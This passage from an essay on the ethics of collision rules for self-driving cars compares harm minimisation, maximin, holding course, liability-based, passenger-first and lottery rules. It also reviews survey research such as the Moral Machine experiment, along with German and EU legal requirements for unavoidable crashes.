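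An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, considers a choice between hitting a child and hitting a grandmother. Counting deaths does not decide between them, and although counting years of life favours the child, the essay warns that this could be ageist. It also quotes the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu's complaint that trolley ethics deals in "seemingly featureless and identical 'human units'". It is difficult to satisfy both objections, because a planner that ignores age to avoid discriminating between the child and the grandmother treats them as identical units.

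*According to Whose Morals?* (2025) warns that software which values young and old lives differently could discriminate unintentionally, and that people might challenge it in court. Leben describes how a planner could weight each person's survival by their remaining years of healthy life, a measure that health services use to ration treatment, but he expects this would outrage the public. Hölzer adds that current cars cannot reliably detect a person's age. The most defensible choice is probably to count every life equally. This may save fewer years of life, but nobody loses protection by growing older.

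Critics also say that harm minimisation selects victims. Leben objects to words such as "hit" and "target", because the program's purpose is to save people. Somebody gets hurt under every collision rule, including one of always braking. But who gets hurt under a braking rule depends on where people are standing, whereas under harm minimisation it depends on how many of them there are, and perhaps on how old or how well protected they are. The objection becomes more serious as the planner uses more such facts, so leaving out helmets and age also weakens this objection.

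### Leben's maximin rule

Rawls, like Harsanyi, asked what people would agree to if they did not know their own position, but he reached a different answer. He imagined them choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their talents, wealth and social position. He thought they would try to make the worst position as good as possible, since any of them might end up in it. Derek Leben applied this idea to cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The planner follows three steps:

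1. It estimates each person's chance of survival under each action.
2. It finds the lowest chance under each action.
3. It takes the action whose lowest chance is highest.

In the case of the passenger and the four pedestrians, the lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves. The car therefore brakes and hits the pedestrians. This raises the worst-off person's chance of survival by 4 percentage points but adds 2.78 expected deaths. The car would still brake if there were forty pedestrians, because only the lowest chance matters.

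The maximin rule looks better when one person faces much more danger than anyone else. In one of Leben's examples, a path towards a cyclist carries a risk of 10 for the passenger and 80 for the cyclist, a total of 90. Suppose another path carries risks of 50 for the passenger and 45 for another driver, a total of 95. A planner that minimises the total heads towards the cyclist, while a maximin planner takes the other path because its highest risk is only 50. Many people would agree that the cyclist should not face such danger just to lower the total slightly. Leben also predicts that, over millions of trips, a car that minimised the total would have fewer collisions, while a maximin car might have fewer fatal ones, and he suggests testing this by simulating traffic.

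When two actions tie on their lowest value, the planner needs a further rule. In his 2017 version, Leben crossed out every tied lowest value and compared what remained. He later noticed that this can go wrong, for example when three people receive (1, 2, 2) under one action and (1, 1, 2) under another. Crossing out every 1 leaves only 2s for both actions, so the planner tosses a coin, even though the first action is better for one person and worse for nobody. Leben now prefers a procedure called leximin, which crosses out a single lowest value for each action and then compares the next lowest. If everyone the car might hit has the same chance of survival, leximin saves the larger group.

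This repair makes the rule very sensitive to small errors in estimated survival chances, including errors too small for any sensor to avoid. If the passenger's chance of survival after a swerve were 0.05, equal to each pedestrian's chance after braking, the car would swerve and save the four, but if it were 0.049, the car would brake and hit them.

Leben gives two replies to the general complaint about such results: people who did not know which of the five they would be might find the maximin verdict more acceptable, and every moral rule leads to some strange results if a machine follows it consistently. Neither reply is very convincing here. Someone equally likely to be any of the five would have a 79 per cent chance of survival if the car swerved and 24 per cent if it braked, and would need an unusual reason to prefer braking.

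Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, questions whether the people behind the veil would choose maximin. Rawls applied it to primary goods, the things everyone needs whatever their aims. Survival is a primary good, but it is not obvious that a probability of survival is one, so the people behind Leben's veil are choosing between gambles. Keeling appeals to the Archimedean property, an axiom of the standard theory of rational choice. It implies that a person who prefers C to B and B to A would give up B for a gamble that yields A with a small enough probability and C otherwise.

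People routinely accept a tiny chance of death for a small benefit, as when they cross a road to buy lunch. A person who followed maximin would refuse to cross at any odds, because the worst result of crossing, death, is worse than the worst result of staying hungry. Rawls could avoid this objection because he assumed that people choosing the basic structure of a society had no probabilities to work with. A trajectory planner has at least rough probabilities, and maximin would make it ignore how likely a person is to end up in the worst position.

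### Holding course

A simpler competing rule is that the car should brake in its lane and never redirect danger towards someone who would otherwise have been safe. It appeals to people who think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, asks how the view that cars should not swerve can be consistent with the common view that the bystander may divert the trolley.

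One answer is that the bystander knows exactly what turning the trolley will do, while a car cannot be sure what swerving will do. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that a car leaving its lane may meet people it has not detected, and that other drivers may react unpredictably. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. He therefore wants braking to be the default until cars can manage these uncertainties. He notes that a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping already permits an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking and does not cause a collision with anyone else.

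This is a good reason to brake, but it does not really compete with harm minimisation. If swerving usually causes more harm than expected, a planner that minimises harm should also brake, and should start swerving once its estimates become reliable. Someone who thinks redirecting harm is wrong in itself would still object to swerving then.

That stricter view has two problems. The first is that a moving car has no neutral course. A car that "does nothing" on a bend leaves the road, so engineers have to decide that holding course means following the lane. The second is that Foot's distinction between harming and helping gives no reason for a driverless car to stay in its lane if the car resembles her tram driver, who injures somebody either way.

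The strict rule also allows no exceptions for scale. It would forbid a car from saving five people in the road by exposing one person to a 1 per cent chance of a broken wrist. A more reasonable version would let a car redirect danger when the new risk was far smaller than the old one, but the designers would then have to specify how much smaller.

### Shielding people who did not create the danger

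Hübner and White would keep harm minimisation but limit whom it covers. The car may minimise harm among people who are already involved in the crash, but it may not draw in anyone who is uninvolved, such as a pedestrian on the pavement or a customer in a café. They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" and do not choose between them:

- On a definition based on rights, people are uninvolved if the car would not harm them unless it changed course.
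- On a definition based on claims, people are uninvolved if they can reasonably expect to be safe where they are and have not accepted the dangers of traffic.

A driver in the next lane is uninvolved under the rights-based definition but involved under the claims-based one. The claims-based definition is easier to defend, because it explains why a person on the pavement deserves more protection than another motorist. It is also fairly easy to program, since a map can mark the pavements. Hübner and White add that human drivers could predict a car with fixed limits more easily than one that was always recalculating the best result. But their limit, like the rule of holding course, needs a figure for how much risk a car may impose on an uninvolved person, because every passing car puts people on the pavement at slight risk.

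Kauppinen instead bases protection on responsibility, drawing on the ethics of self-defence. If three robbers are trying to kill one innocent person, a defender may kill all three if necessary, because they have lost their right not to be harmed in that way, which Kauppinen calls being liable to the harm. On his view, people can become liable by voluntarily doing something that foreseeably endangers others when they had a reasonable alternative. They need not deserve the harm. The runners in Reckless are young men having fun, but they would not be wronged if the danger they created fell on them rather than on Sven.

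Liability comes in degrees. A careful driver whose car suddenly fails is slightly liable, while one rushing a heart-attack victim to hospital is probably not liable at all. An engineer might therefore try to represent liability by weighting harm to reckless people less heavily. The truck would avoid Sven only if each runner's death counted for less than a third as much as his, or less than a tenth if there were ten runners. No fixed reduction protects Sven from every possible number of runners, so the designers would have to either forbid the swerve outright or accept that a large enough reckless group could outweigh him.

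A greater difficulty is that cars cannot judge responsibility well. A camera may be unable to distinguish a drunken student from a man fleeing an attacker, and a small child who runs into the road is not responsible at all. Some cases are clearer, such as The Ethics Centre's example of a driver who plays "chicken" with an autonomous car by heading straight for it on the wrong side of the road. A car that always minimised harm might endanger its own passengers to save him, and he could exploit that. Kauppinen accepts that people are usually better than machines at judging responsibility. He treats this as a reason to restrict self-driving vehicles where they would often meet people, though he would weigh it against the reduction in total risk.

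Kauppinen also concludes that choosing to use a self-driving vehicle typically makes a person somewhat liable, so designers should, other things being equal, shift risk from bystanders to users. This seems right for an adult who could easily have taken the train, but not for a child in the back seat. It is also less convincing if the passenger would otherwise have driven. If driverless cars are safer for pedestrians than human drivers, the passenger has reduced the danger to others by choosing one.

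### Protecting passengers first

A self-protective rule instead puts the passengers' safety first. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, seemed to endorse it in an interview with the American magazine *Car and Driver*. He said that if a car could certainly save the people inside it, it should do so. He argued that a car has more control over what happens to its occupants, and that sacrificing them might not save anyone outside.

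After critical headlines, Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, denied that it had decided in favour of occupants and said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. The company did not say in this retraction what a Mercedes would do in an unavoidable collision.

Von Hugo's reason is partly sound. A planner should discount benefits it is unlikely to achieve, and it often has better information about its own passengers than about strangers. But a harm-minimising planner already does this discounting when it multiplies each harm by its probability. The reason does not justify favouring passengers when the estimates for everyone are equally good.

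Another argument for always putting passengers first is that a manufacturer owes its customers special care, as a taxi driver does. Such a duty can justify good seat belts and strong doors, which protect passengers without endangering anyone else. It is much less clear that a customer can buy the right to shift danger onto a stranger who gets nothing from the sale. Applied without exceptions, the rule would let a car kill several pedestrians to prevent a minor injury to its passenger.

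According to Hübner and White, Gogoll and Müller argue that even selfish buyers should not want every car to put its own passengers first. Suppose a person's yearly risk of death is 2 in a million if all cars minimise harm and 3 in a million if all cars protect their own passengers. Someone with the only self-protective car would have a risk of 1 in a million, and someone with the only harm-minimising car would have a risk of 4 in a million. Each buyer is safer with a self-protective car whatever others choose, but if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 3 in a million instead of 2. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is for the state to require the same setting in every car. The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on people facing similar risks. A person who hardly ever leaves their car might still be safer if all cars protected their own passengers.

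### Lotteries

The last competing rule leaves the choice to chance. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one person or five others may toss a coin, which gives each of the six an equal chance. According to Katharina Rasmussen's *Should the probabilities count?* (2012), such proposals rest on the idea that fairness requires people to decide without adding up numbers.

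If the car with four pedestrians ahead tossed a coin to decide whether to swerve, the passenger would have a 0.50 chance of survival and each pedestrian 0.52. The expected number of deaths would be 2.42, compared with 1.03 if the car always swerved. A weighted lottery is a compromise in which each side's chance of being favoured is proportional to the number of people on it. The car would then swerve four times out of five, giving the passenger a 0.21 chance of survival and each pedestrian 0.80, with 1.59 expected deaths.

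A lottery is the rule least open to the charge of selecting victims, since nobody loses because of their age, their helmet or the size of their group. But it leads to more deaths, and the four pedestrians would probably not feel more respected by a coin toss than by a rule that counted them. A car that behaves randomly is also harder for other road users to predict. Lotteries make most sense when nothing else distinguishes the options. Leben uses one when two actions give exactly the same set of survival chances. Software that calculates to several decimal places will hardly ever produce exact ties, so engineers would have to treat estimates as equal when they differed by less than the likely error. A coin toss would suit the case of the two motorcyclists, once the planner leaves out their helmets.

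### The rules applied to two cases

The table applies each rule to the car with four pedestrians ahead and to a version of Reckless in which a driverless truck replaces the human-driven vehicle. The table treats the four pedestrians as not reckless. In Reckless, anyone the truck hits has a 0.05 chance of survival, everyone else has a 0.99 chance, and the truck's occupants are equally safe either way.

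| Rule | One passenger or four pedestrians | Three reckless runners or one man on the footpath |
|---|---|---|
| Harm minimisation | Swerves into the wall | Steers at the man on the footpath |
| Maximin, with leximin for ties | Brakes and hits the pedestrians | Steers at the man on the footpath |
| Holding course | Brakes and hits the pedestrians | Brakes and hits the runners |
| Shielding the uninvolved, defined by rights | Brakes and hits the pedestrians | Brakes and hits the runners |
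| Shielding the uninvolved, defined by claims | Swerves into the wall | Brakes and hits the runners |
| Kauppinen's liability rule | Swerves into the wall | Brakes and hits the runners |
| Passengers first | Brakes and hits the pedestrians | Gives no answer |
| Coin toss | Either, with equal chances | Either, with equal chances |
| Weighted lottery | Swerves four times in five | Steers at the man three times in four |

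## Whose preferences the rule should follow

Philosophers have not agreed on a collision rule, but somebody has to choose one before the machines are sold. The choice could fall to the owner, the maker or a legislature. Since 2015 researchers have asked the public what it wants, and the answers affect the case for letting each of these three choose.

### What people want from other people's cars

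*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of American residents. The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each 25 cents.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people judged it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

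The next two surveys found a gap between what people approved of and what they would buy. In the third, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with somebody else, in some cases a relative. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a self-protective car was 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for a harm-minimising car that would sacrifice them and a relative. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a rule for other people's cars, but only 33 as a rule for a car they might buy.

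Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Most people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised harm, yet each person is tempted to ride in a car that protects its passengers and let others make the sacrifice. Governments often solve such problems by requiring everyone to cooperate, so the last two surveys asked about regulation. The 376 people in the fifth survey were more willing to see the sacrifice legally enforced for algorithms than for human drivers, but on average they leaned against enforcement in every scenario. Among the 393 people in the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

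Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a mandate could cause more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars than it would prevent in dilemmas.

The warning is reasonable, but these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be. Each person had just imagined a crash in which the car kills its own passenger, which most people don't think about when they choose a car. The researchers say that opinion on such a new issue may not last. The question about buying also matters less for robotaxis, because the operator chooses the software and the passenger only decides whether to take the ride.

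### The Moral Machine

A much larger project, the Moral Machine, was a website where visitors chose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should save and which it should kill. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Dilemmas came in sessions of 13. Each group had between one and five characters, and the software varied nine things:

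- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or elderly people
- people crossing legally or illegally
- people of higher or lower social status
- fit or less fit people
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Because the software varied these features independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a group's chance of being spared. Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones, so visitors chose the young roughly three times in four. They had weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of higher status, and a still weaker preference for pedestrians over passengers.

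Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these differences reversed a preference. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin America and France. The preference for saving the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. The Southern cluster also had a strong preference for saving women and a weaker preference than the other clusters for saving humans over pets. A company that wanted its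 cars to follow local opinion would therefore have to protect elderly pedestrians more in some countries than in others.

Visitors to the website chose to take part. Of the 586,000 who gave their details, most were young and college-educated, and only 27 per cent were women. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the national population, the order of the preferences hardly changed, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. Age and sex are therefore less likely to have distorted the American results, but reweighting cannot correct for other ways in which people who enjoy such a website may differ from other people.

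The scenarios also left out uncertainty. Every character was certain to live or die, and the car always knew who was a child and who was a doctor. Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, responded to the criticism that this is unrealistic. He told Inside Science that over millions of trips, a car's lane position creates similar trade-offs between cyclists and passengers. He calls this the statistical trolley problem.

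Shariff is right that such choices exist, but the Moral Machine does not supply the numbers a planner needs to make them. The 49-point gap measures how often visitors favoured the young, not how many elderly people they would sacrifice for one child or how much extra risk to an elderly cyclist they would accept to make a child slightly safer.

### The option to treat people equally

A visitor to the Moral Machine website who thought that a car should ignore sex could not say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. They asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States how cars should be programmed, in samples chosen to resemble the national populations. About half had to choose between two groups, as on the website, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat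 the two groups equally.

When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent saved women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made visitors choose between black and white people. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

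In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the options. The first two were described as killing one group to save another, but the third only as treating lives equally. They pointed out that the third could just as accurately have been described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a second survey, Bigman and Gray instead described it as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, and this change in wording lowered the share choosing it by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

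The reply also included new data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors. After their session, they had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, and could put a slider in the middle to treat both groups equally. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, although the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. For age, they still favoured the young. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled some answers towards those choices.

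"Treat people equally" is also an incomplete instruction. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that it specifies which facts a car should ignore but not which way it should steer. They gave 102 people a concrete third option in each dilemma, in which the car would stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose the third option 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant choosing at random and 61 per cent when it meant alternating.

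The table compares the share who chose the impartial option in this survey and in Bigman and Gray's reworded one.

| Choice between | Bigman and Gray, reworded survey | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A man and a woman | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| People of higher and lower status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| A young and an elderly person | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The newer survey is small, so its exact percentages are uncertain, but the two surveys agree on the order, and both are consistent with the slider results. The public does not seem to want cars to consider sex or status. People are divided on age, and a small change in the question can reverse the majority. Opinion on age is therefore too unstable to support a rule that gives children priority.

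### What a popular preference can justify

Even a stable preference might be a bad one. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović compares the question to abortion, euthanasia and capital punishment, where a referendum would not settle what is right. The Moral Machine's results support this objection. People in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly, and Awad and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of inequality may have shaped their choices. A car programmed to follow those choices would give poorer people less protection because their society already treated them worse.

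Awad and colleagues say that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy, but that carmakers and regulators should know them, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules offend them. They expect a strong backlash, for instance, the first time a car sacrifices a child. A government that wants cars to ignore age, as a German ethics commission recommended in 2017, will have to explain why. Surveys used this way help predict how the public will react to a rule, but the case for the rule has to rest on other reasons.

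### Letting the owner choose

Millar's comparison of the passenger to a patient considering chemotherapy suggests that the person in the car should decide. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control that would let them. It has three settings: altruistic puts other people first, impartial counts everyone equally, and egoistic puts the passengers first. If the passengers are in no danger, the setting makes no difference and the car minimises deaths.

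A more refined version turns smoothly between the extremes. The passenger's life has a weight of x and a stranger's has a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the action with the lower result. At x = 0.6, the passenger counts for one and a half times as much as a stranger. Suppose swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian:

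- Swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Staying on course: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 0.7, staying on course would score 0.28, so the car would hit the pedestrian, but an impartial car would still swerve.

Contissa and colleagues give a legal reason for the knob. In many countries, a driver who kills somebody to save their own life may be able to plead necessity. A programmer is in no danger, so the same plea may fail. If passengers choose the setting, the decision is made by somebody whose life is at stake. Passengers could still owe compensation, and insurers would probably charge more for an egoistic setting.

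The main objection is that the comparison with chemotherapy fails, because a patient who accepts or refuses treatment mostly risks their own life, while an egoistic passenger puts strangers at risk. Bracanović argues that such a passenger uses other people merely as a means, since pedestrians have not agreed to die so that a car's owner can live. He also cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves. Higher premiums would discourage some people from choosing the egoistic setting, but a rich owner could pay them. Letting passengers choose the altruistic setting is much easier to defend, because they take on the extra risk themselves. Even then, a parent should not be able to choose it for a child in the car.

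### One setting for every car

Gogoll and Müller propose that the state solve the prisoner's dilemma between selfish buyers by requiring one setting for all cars, which they think is in everybody's own interest. In *Autonomous cars*, Pan (2022) summarises an example in which three people travel in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1 if both cars minimise harm and 1.5 if both protect their own passengers.

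These figures are easy to reconstruct. Suppose two people share one car and the third travels alone, and each is equally likely to have any of the three seats. The cars meet on a cliff road, and one of them must go over the edge. A harm-minimising car gives way if it carries fewer people, while a self-protective car never gives way. When neither car gives way, each is equally likely to fall. A person's chance of dying then depends on both settings:

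| | Other car minimises harm | Other car protects its passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car minimises harm** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Own car protects its passengers** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A person is safer in a self-protective car whatever the other car does, but if everybody chooses one, each person's chance of dying rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Gogoll and Müller add that people who begin with a generous setting will notice selfish drivers taking advantage of them and eventually switch too. Nobody can prevent this outcome alone, so the two want a law that binds manufacturers.

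Kumfer and Burgess's computer simulations of unavoidable crashes, cited in Sell's (2023) *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis in favour of a mandate, give some evidence of how much the choice of setting matters. Harm minimisation led to the fewest deaths. The next-best rule led to about 2.9 times as many, and self-protection led to the second-highest number of all the rules tested. A rule designed to minimise deaths should do well on a count of deaths, so only the size of the gap is informative, and that depends on which crashes the programmers chose to simulate.

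The table also leaves out pedestrians, who have no car settings to choose and cannot offer passengers anything in return for protection. A passenger who rarely walks therefore has little self-interested reason to accept a mandate. The better argument is that pedestrians should not face extra danger just because they cannot bargain.

Bracanović opposes both a mandate and a knob. One of his reasons comes from the German commission, which worried that the state would be paternalistic if it prescribed the correct choice in matters of life and death. This objection is unconvincing when the choice endangers others. Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, while a rule against egoistic settings would restrict passengers for the good of strangers, as a speed limit partly does. The objection is stronger if the law requires passengers to die for others.

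His other main reason is that a mandate would sacrifice some people to save more, as the survival lottery does. He would prefer cars with no ethics settings, meaning no programmed rule for choosing one life over another. But a car without such a rule still behaves in some way in a crash, so a law requiring all cars to be built this way would also impose a common setting, though a different one from Gogoll and Müller's.

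### Makers and legislatures

Unless somebody else decides, the makers choose the rule. They know what their sensors can detect and how well their cars steer, and they can correct a bad rule with a software update. But Contissa and colleagues expect the market to push makers towards protecting passengers, since the passenger usually chooses which car to buy or hire. Different makers might also choose different rules, which would make the cars harder for other road users to predict.

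A legislature answers to pedestrians as well as passengers and can bind every maker at once. So far legislatures have done little about these dilemmas. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes even Germany's pioneering 2021 act in terms of their "(non-)regulation". A legislature can be slow, and it can pass an unjust rule because it is popular. Even so, it is the best placed of the three to decide how strangers' lives count against passengers', because it is the only one that people outside the car can vote out. Makers would still have to estimate the probabilities.

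The law could limit how far a car may favour its passengers instead of requiring complete impartiality. Suppose a passenger could count for at most twice as much as a stranger. If someone was certain to die either way, the car could protect one passenger over one pedestrian but would have to sacrifice that passenger to save ten. This would fit the answers that Bonnefon and colleagues received in both cases, and it might put off fewer buyers than a strict harm-minimising rule. It would also put people outside the car at greater risk than an impartial rule would. If the planner used the same weights in ordinary traffic, the car would leave cyclists slightly less room whenever doing so made its passengers safer.

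## What the law requires of a machine that cannot avoid harm

Germany has legislated on unavoidable collisions more directly than most countries. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a fourteen-member commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote 20 rules for driverless cars, and parliament turned some of them into law in 2021.

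### The German commission's rules

The commission wanted engineers above all to prevent dilemmas, through better sensors and brakes, defensive driving and, where necessary, limits on where the cars may go. Three of its rules cover accidents that happen anyway:

- Rule 7 gives human life top priority. A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person.
- Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission held that engineers cannot standardise these decisions or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".
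- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another and sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The commission knew that rule 7 could sometimes lead to greater harm. A car that protects a person by damaging a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and damage to the electricity grid could endanger a whole city. Cars could not yet estimate such consequences, so the commission preferred a simple rule that engineers could implement and would reduce harm in most cases.

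Its argument for rule 8 comes from criminal law. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may consider the circumstances afterwards and decide that the driver was not culpable. A programmer has to write the instruction before those circumstances exist. This is a good reason not to copy court judgments into software, but it doesn't establish what engineers should write instead.

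### The duty in the Road Traffic Act

In 2021 parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow cars without drivers in approved areas. The duty appears in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill. Each car must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce damage.
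2. If damage to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system takes account of how important each interest is, and protecting human life has the highest priority.
3. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system does not weight those lives further by personal characteristics.

The government said it chose an abstract rule because a list of dilemmas would always have gaps. The bill adopts the commission's ban on ranking people but leaves out its ban on sacrificing uninvolved people. It also does not mention the number of people in danger. A planner that spares the larger group therefore does not seem to break the third condition, since the size of a group is not a personal characteristic.

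The first and third conditions can conflict. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, so a system designed only to reduce damage would steer away from the older person. But the government's notes list age and physical constitution among the characteristics that must not count. So the planner apparently has to estimate injuries as if everyone had the same body.

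The transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) added technical requirements in its *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance. A car must detect the people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to all protected interests, and then brake or swerve accordingly. It must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers nobody inside or outside the car.

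When a car can save its passengers' lives only by endangering other people's, the ordinance also forbids it to protect those people less than its passengers. The egoistic setting of the ethical knob would therefore be illegal in Germany, as would a limit that let a passenger count for up to twice as much as a stranger. Engineers may count passengers and strangers equally, but it is less clear whether they may put strangers first. The commission imagined a driver on a hillside road who could save children playing ahead only by driving over a cliff, and held that nobody should have a duty to die for others merely because they are using a car.

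These duties have hardly been tested on the road. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports that manufacturers had not introduced driverless cars in Germany in significant numbers by May 2026, although many cities were running trials.

### The hijacked airliner

Any German statute on dilemmas also has to respect the constitution. The most relevant judgment concerns the Aviation Security Act, which had authorised the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that somebody intended to use to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) found this incompatible with the right to life and human dignity to the extent that it affected innocent people on board. According to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*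 (2006), the federal parliament also lacked the power to pass such a law. The legal scholar Lepsius asked whether security concerns may override individual lives under the German constitution, and summed up the court's answer as "definitely not".

The court reasoned that the state would be treating the passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others. It made no difference that they would probably have died within minutes anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it remains.

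The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving thought that lawmakers should follow this judgment, but that programmers were in a different position because they make a forecast before anyone knows who will be hurt. Programming that minimises the number of victims could therefore respect human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user equally, because it would then have been in the interest even of those who later died. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. It still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

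The programmer's ignorance of who will be harmed does not distinguish the two cases as well as the commission suggests. Parliament also passed the Aviation Security Act before anyone knew which passengers it would affect, and the law might have made everyone slightly safer, including people who fly often. A defender could reply that a minister would have had to give the order, knowing which aircraft it concerned, whereas nobody gives an order when a car swerves. But by the time the car swerves, its sensors have detected a particular person, and the software applies its instruction to that person.

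The commission's condition of equal benefit is also hard to meet. Suppose a regular walker and a regular robotaxi passenger face these yearly risks of death on the road (the figures are invented).

| Who or what drives the cars | Walker, per million | Passenger, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 8 |
| Software that always brakes in lane | 5 | 2 |
| Software that minimises harm | 3 | 3 |

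Harm-minimising software reduces both risks compared with human drivers, one by 7 and the other by 5, but it increases the passenger's risk compared with software that always brakes. The commission did not say which comparison matters. Almost any rule will pass if it only has to improve on human driving, but probably none will if it has to benefit everyone equally compared with the best alternative.

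The judgment also covers killings that do not use people as a means. A pilot who shoots down a hijacked airliner would succeed even if the passengers survived, so under the doctrine of double effect their deaths are a side effect, like the death of the man on Foot's second track. A pedestrian killed by a swerve on to the pavement also dies as a side effect, but would otherwise have lived, so the court's reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly.

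It applies less clearly if the car is certain to hit one of two groups and everyone in both is already in danger. The commission thought it might be reasonable in that case to require whichever course kills the fewest people, but its members could not agree, and they recommended further study.

The constitution restricts the state more directly than it restricts a carmaker. A statute ordering cars to swerve at bystanders would be an obvious target for a constitutional challenge. If a manufacturer chose to program the same swerve, the constitutional question would arise only indirectly, because the state had licensed the car.

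### Rules elsewhere in Europe

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by the Horizon 2020 Commission Expert Group advising the European Commission, instead treats dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. The group doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It considered the car's behaviour acceptable if that behaviour followed from how the car distributes risk in all its driving, and if that distribution made roads safer and protected different kinds of road user more equally. For example, a car might have to drive more cautiously around cyclists because they are more vulnerable.

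This advice suits real trajectory planners, which usually have no separate program for dilemmas. But somebody must still decide, at an earlier stage, which distribution of risk is fair.

The advice is not binding, but the EU's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles are. Like the German rules, they prohibit the system from weighting lives by personal characteristics and from giving people outside the vehicle less protection than people inside. As of May 2026, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a manufacturer could use this EU approval only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles. *According to Whose Morals?* describes the EU's general law on artificial intelligence as requiring transparency and human oversight without prescribing moral rules.

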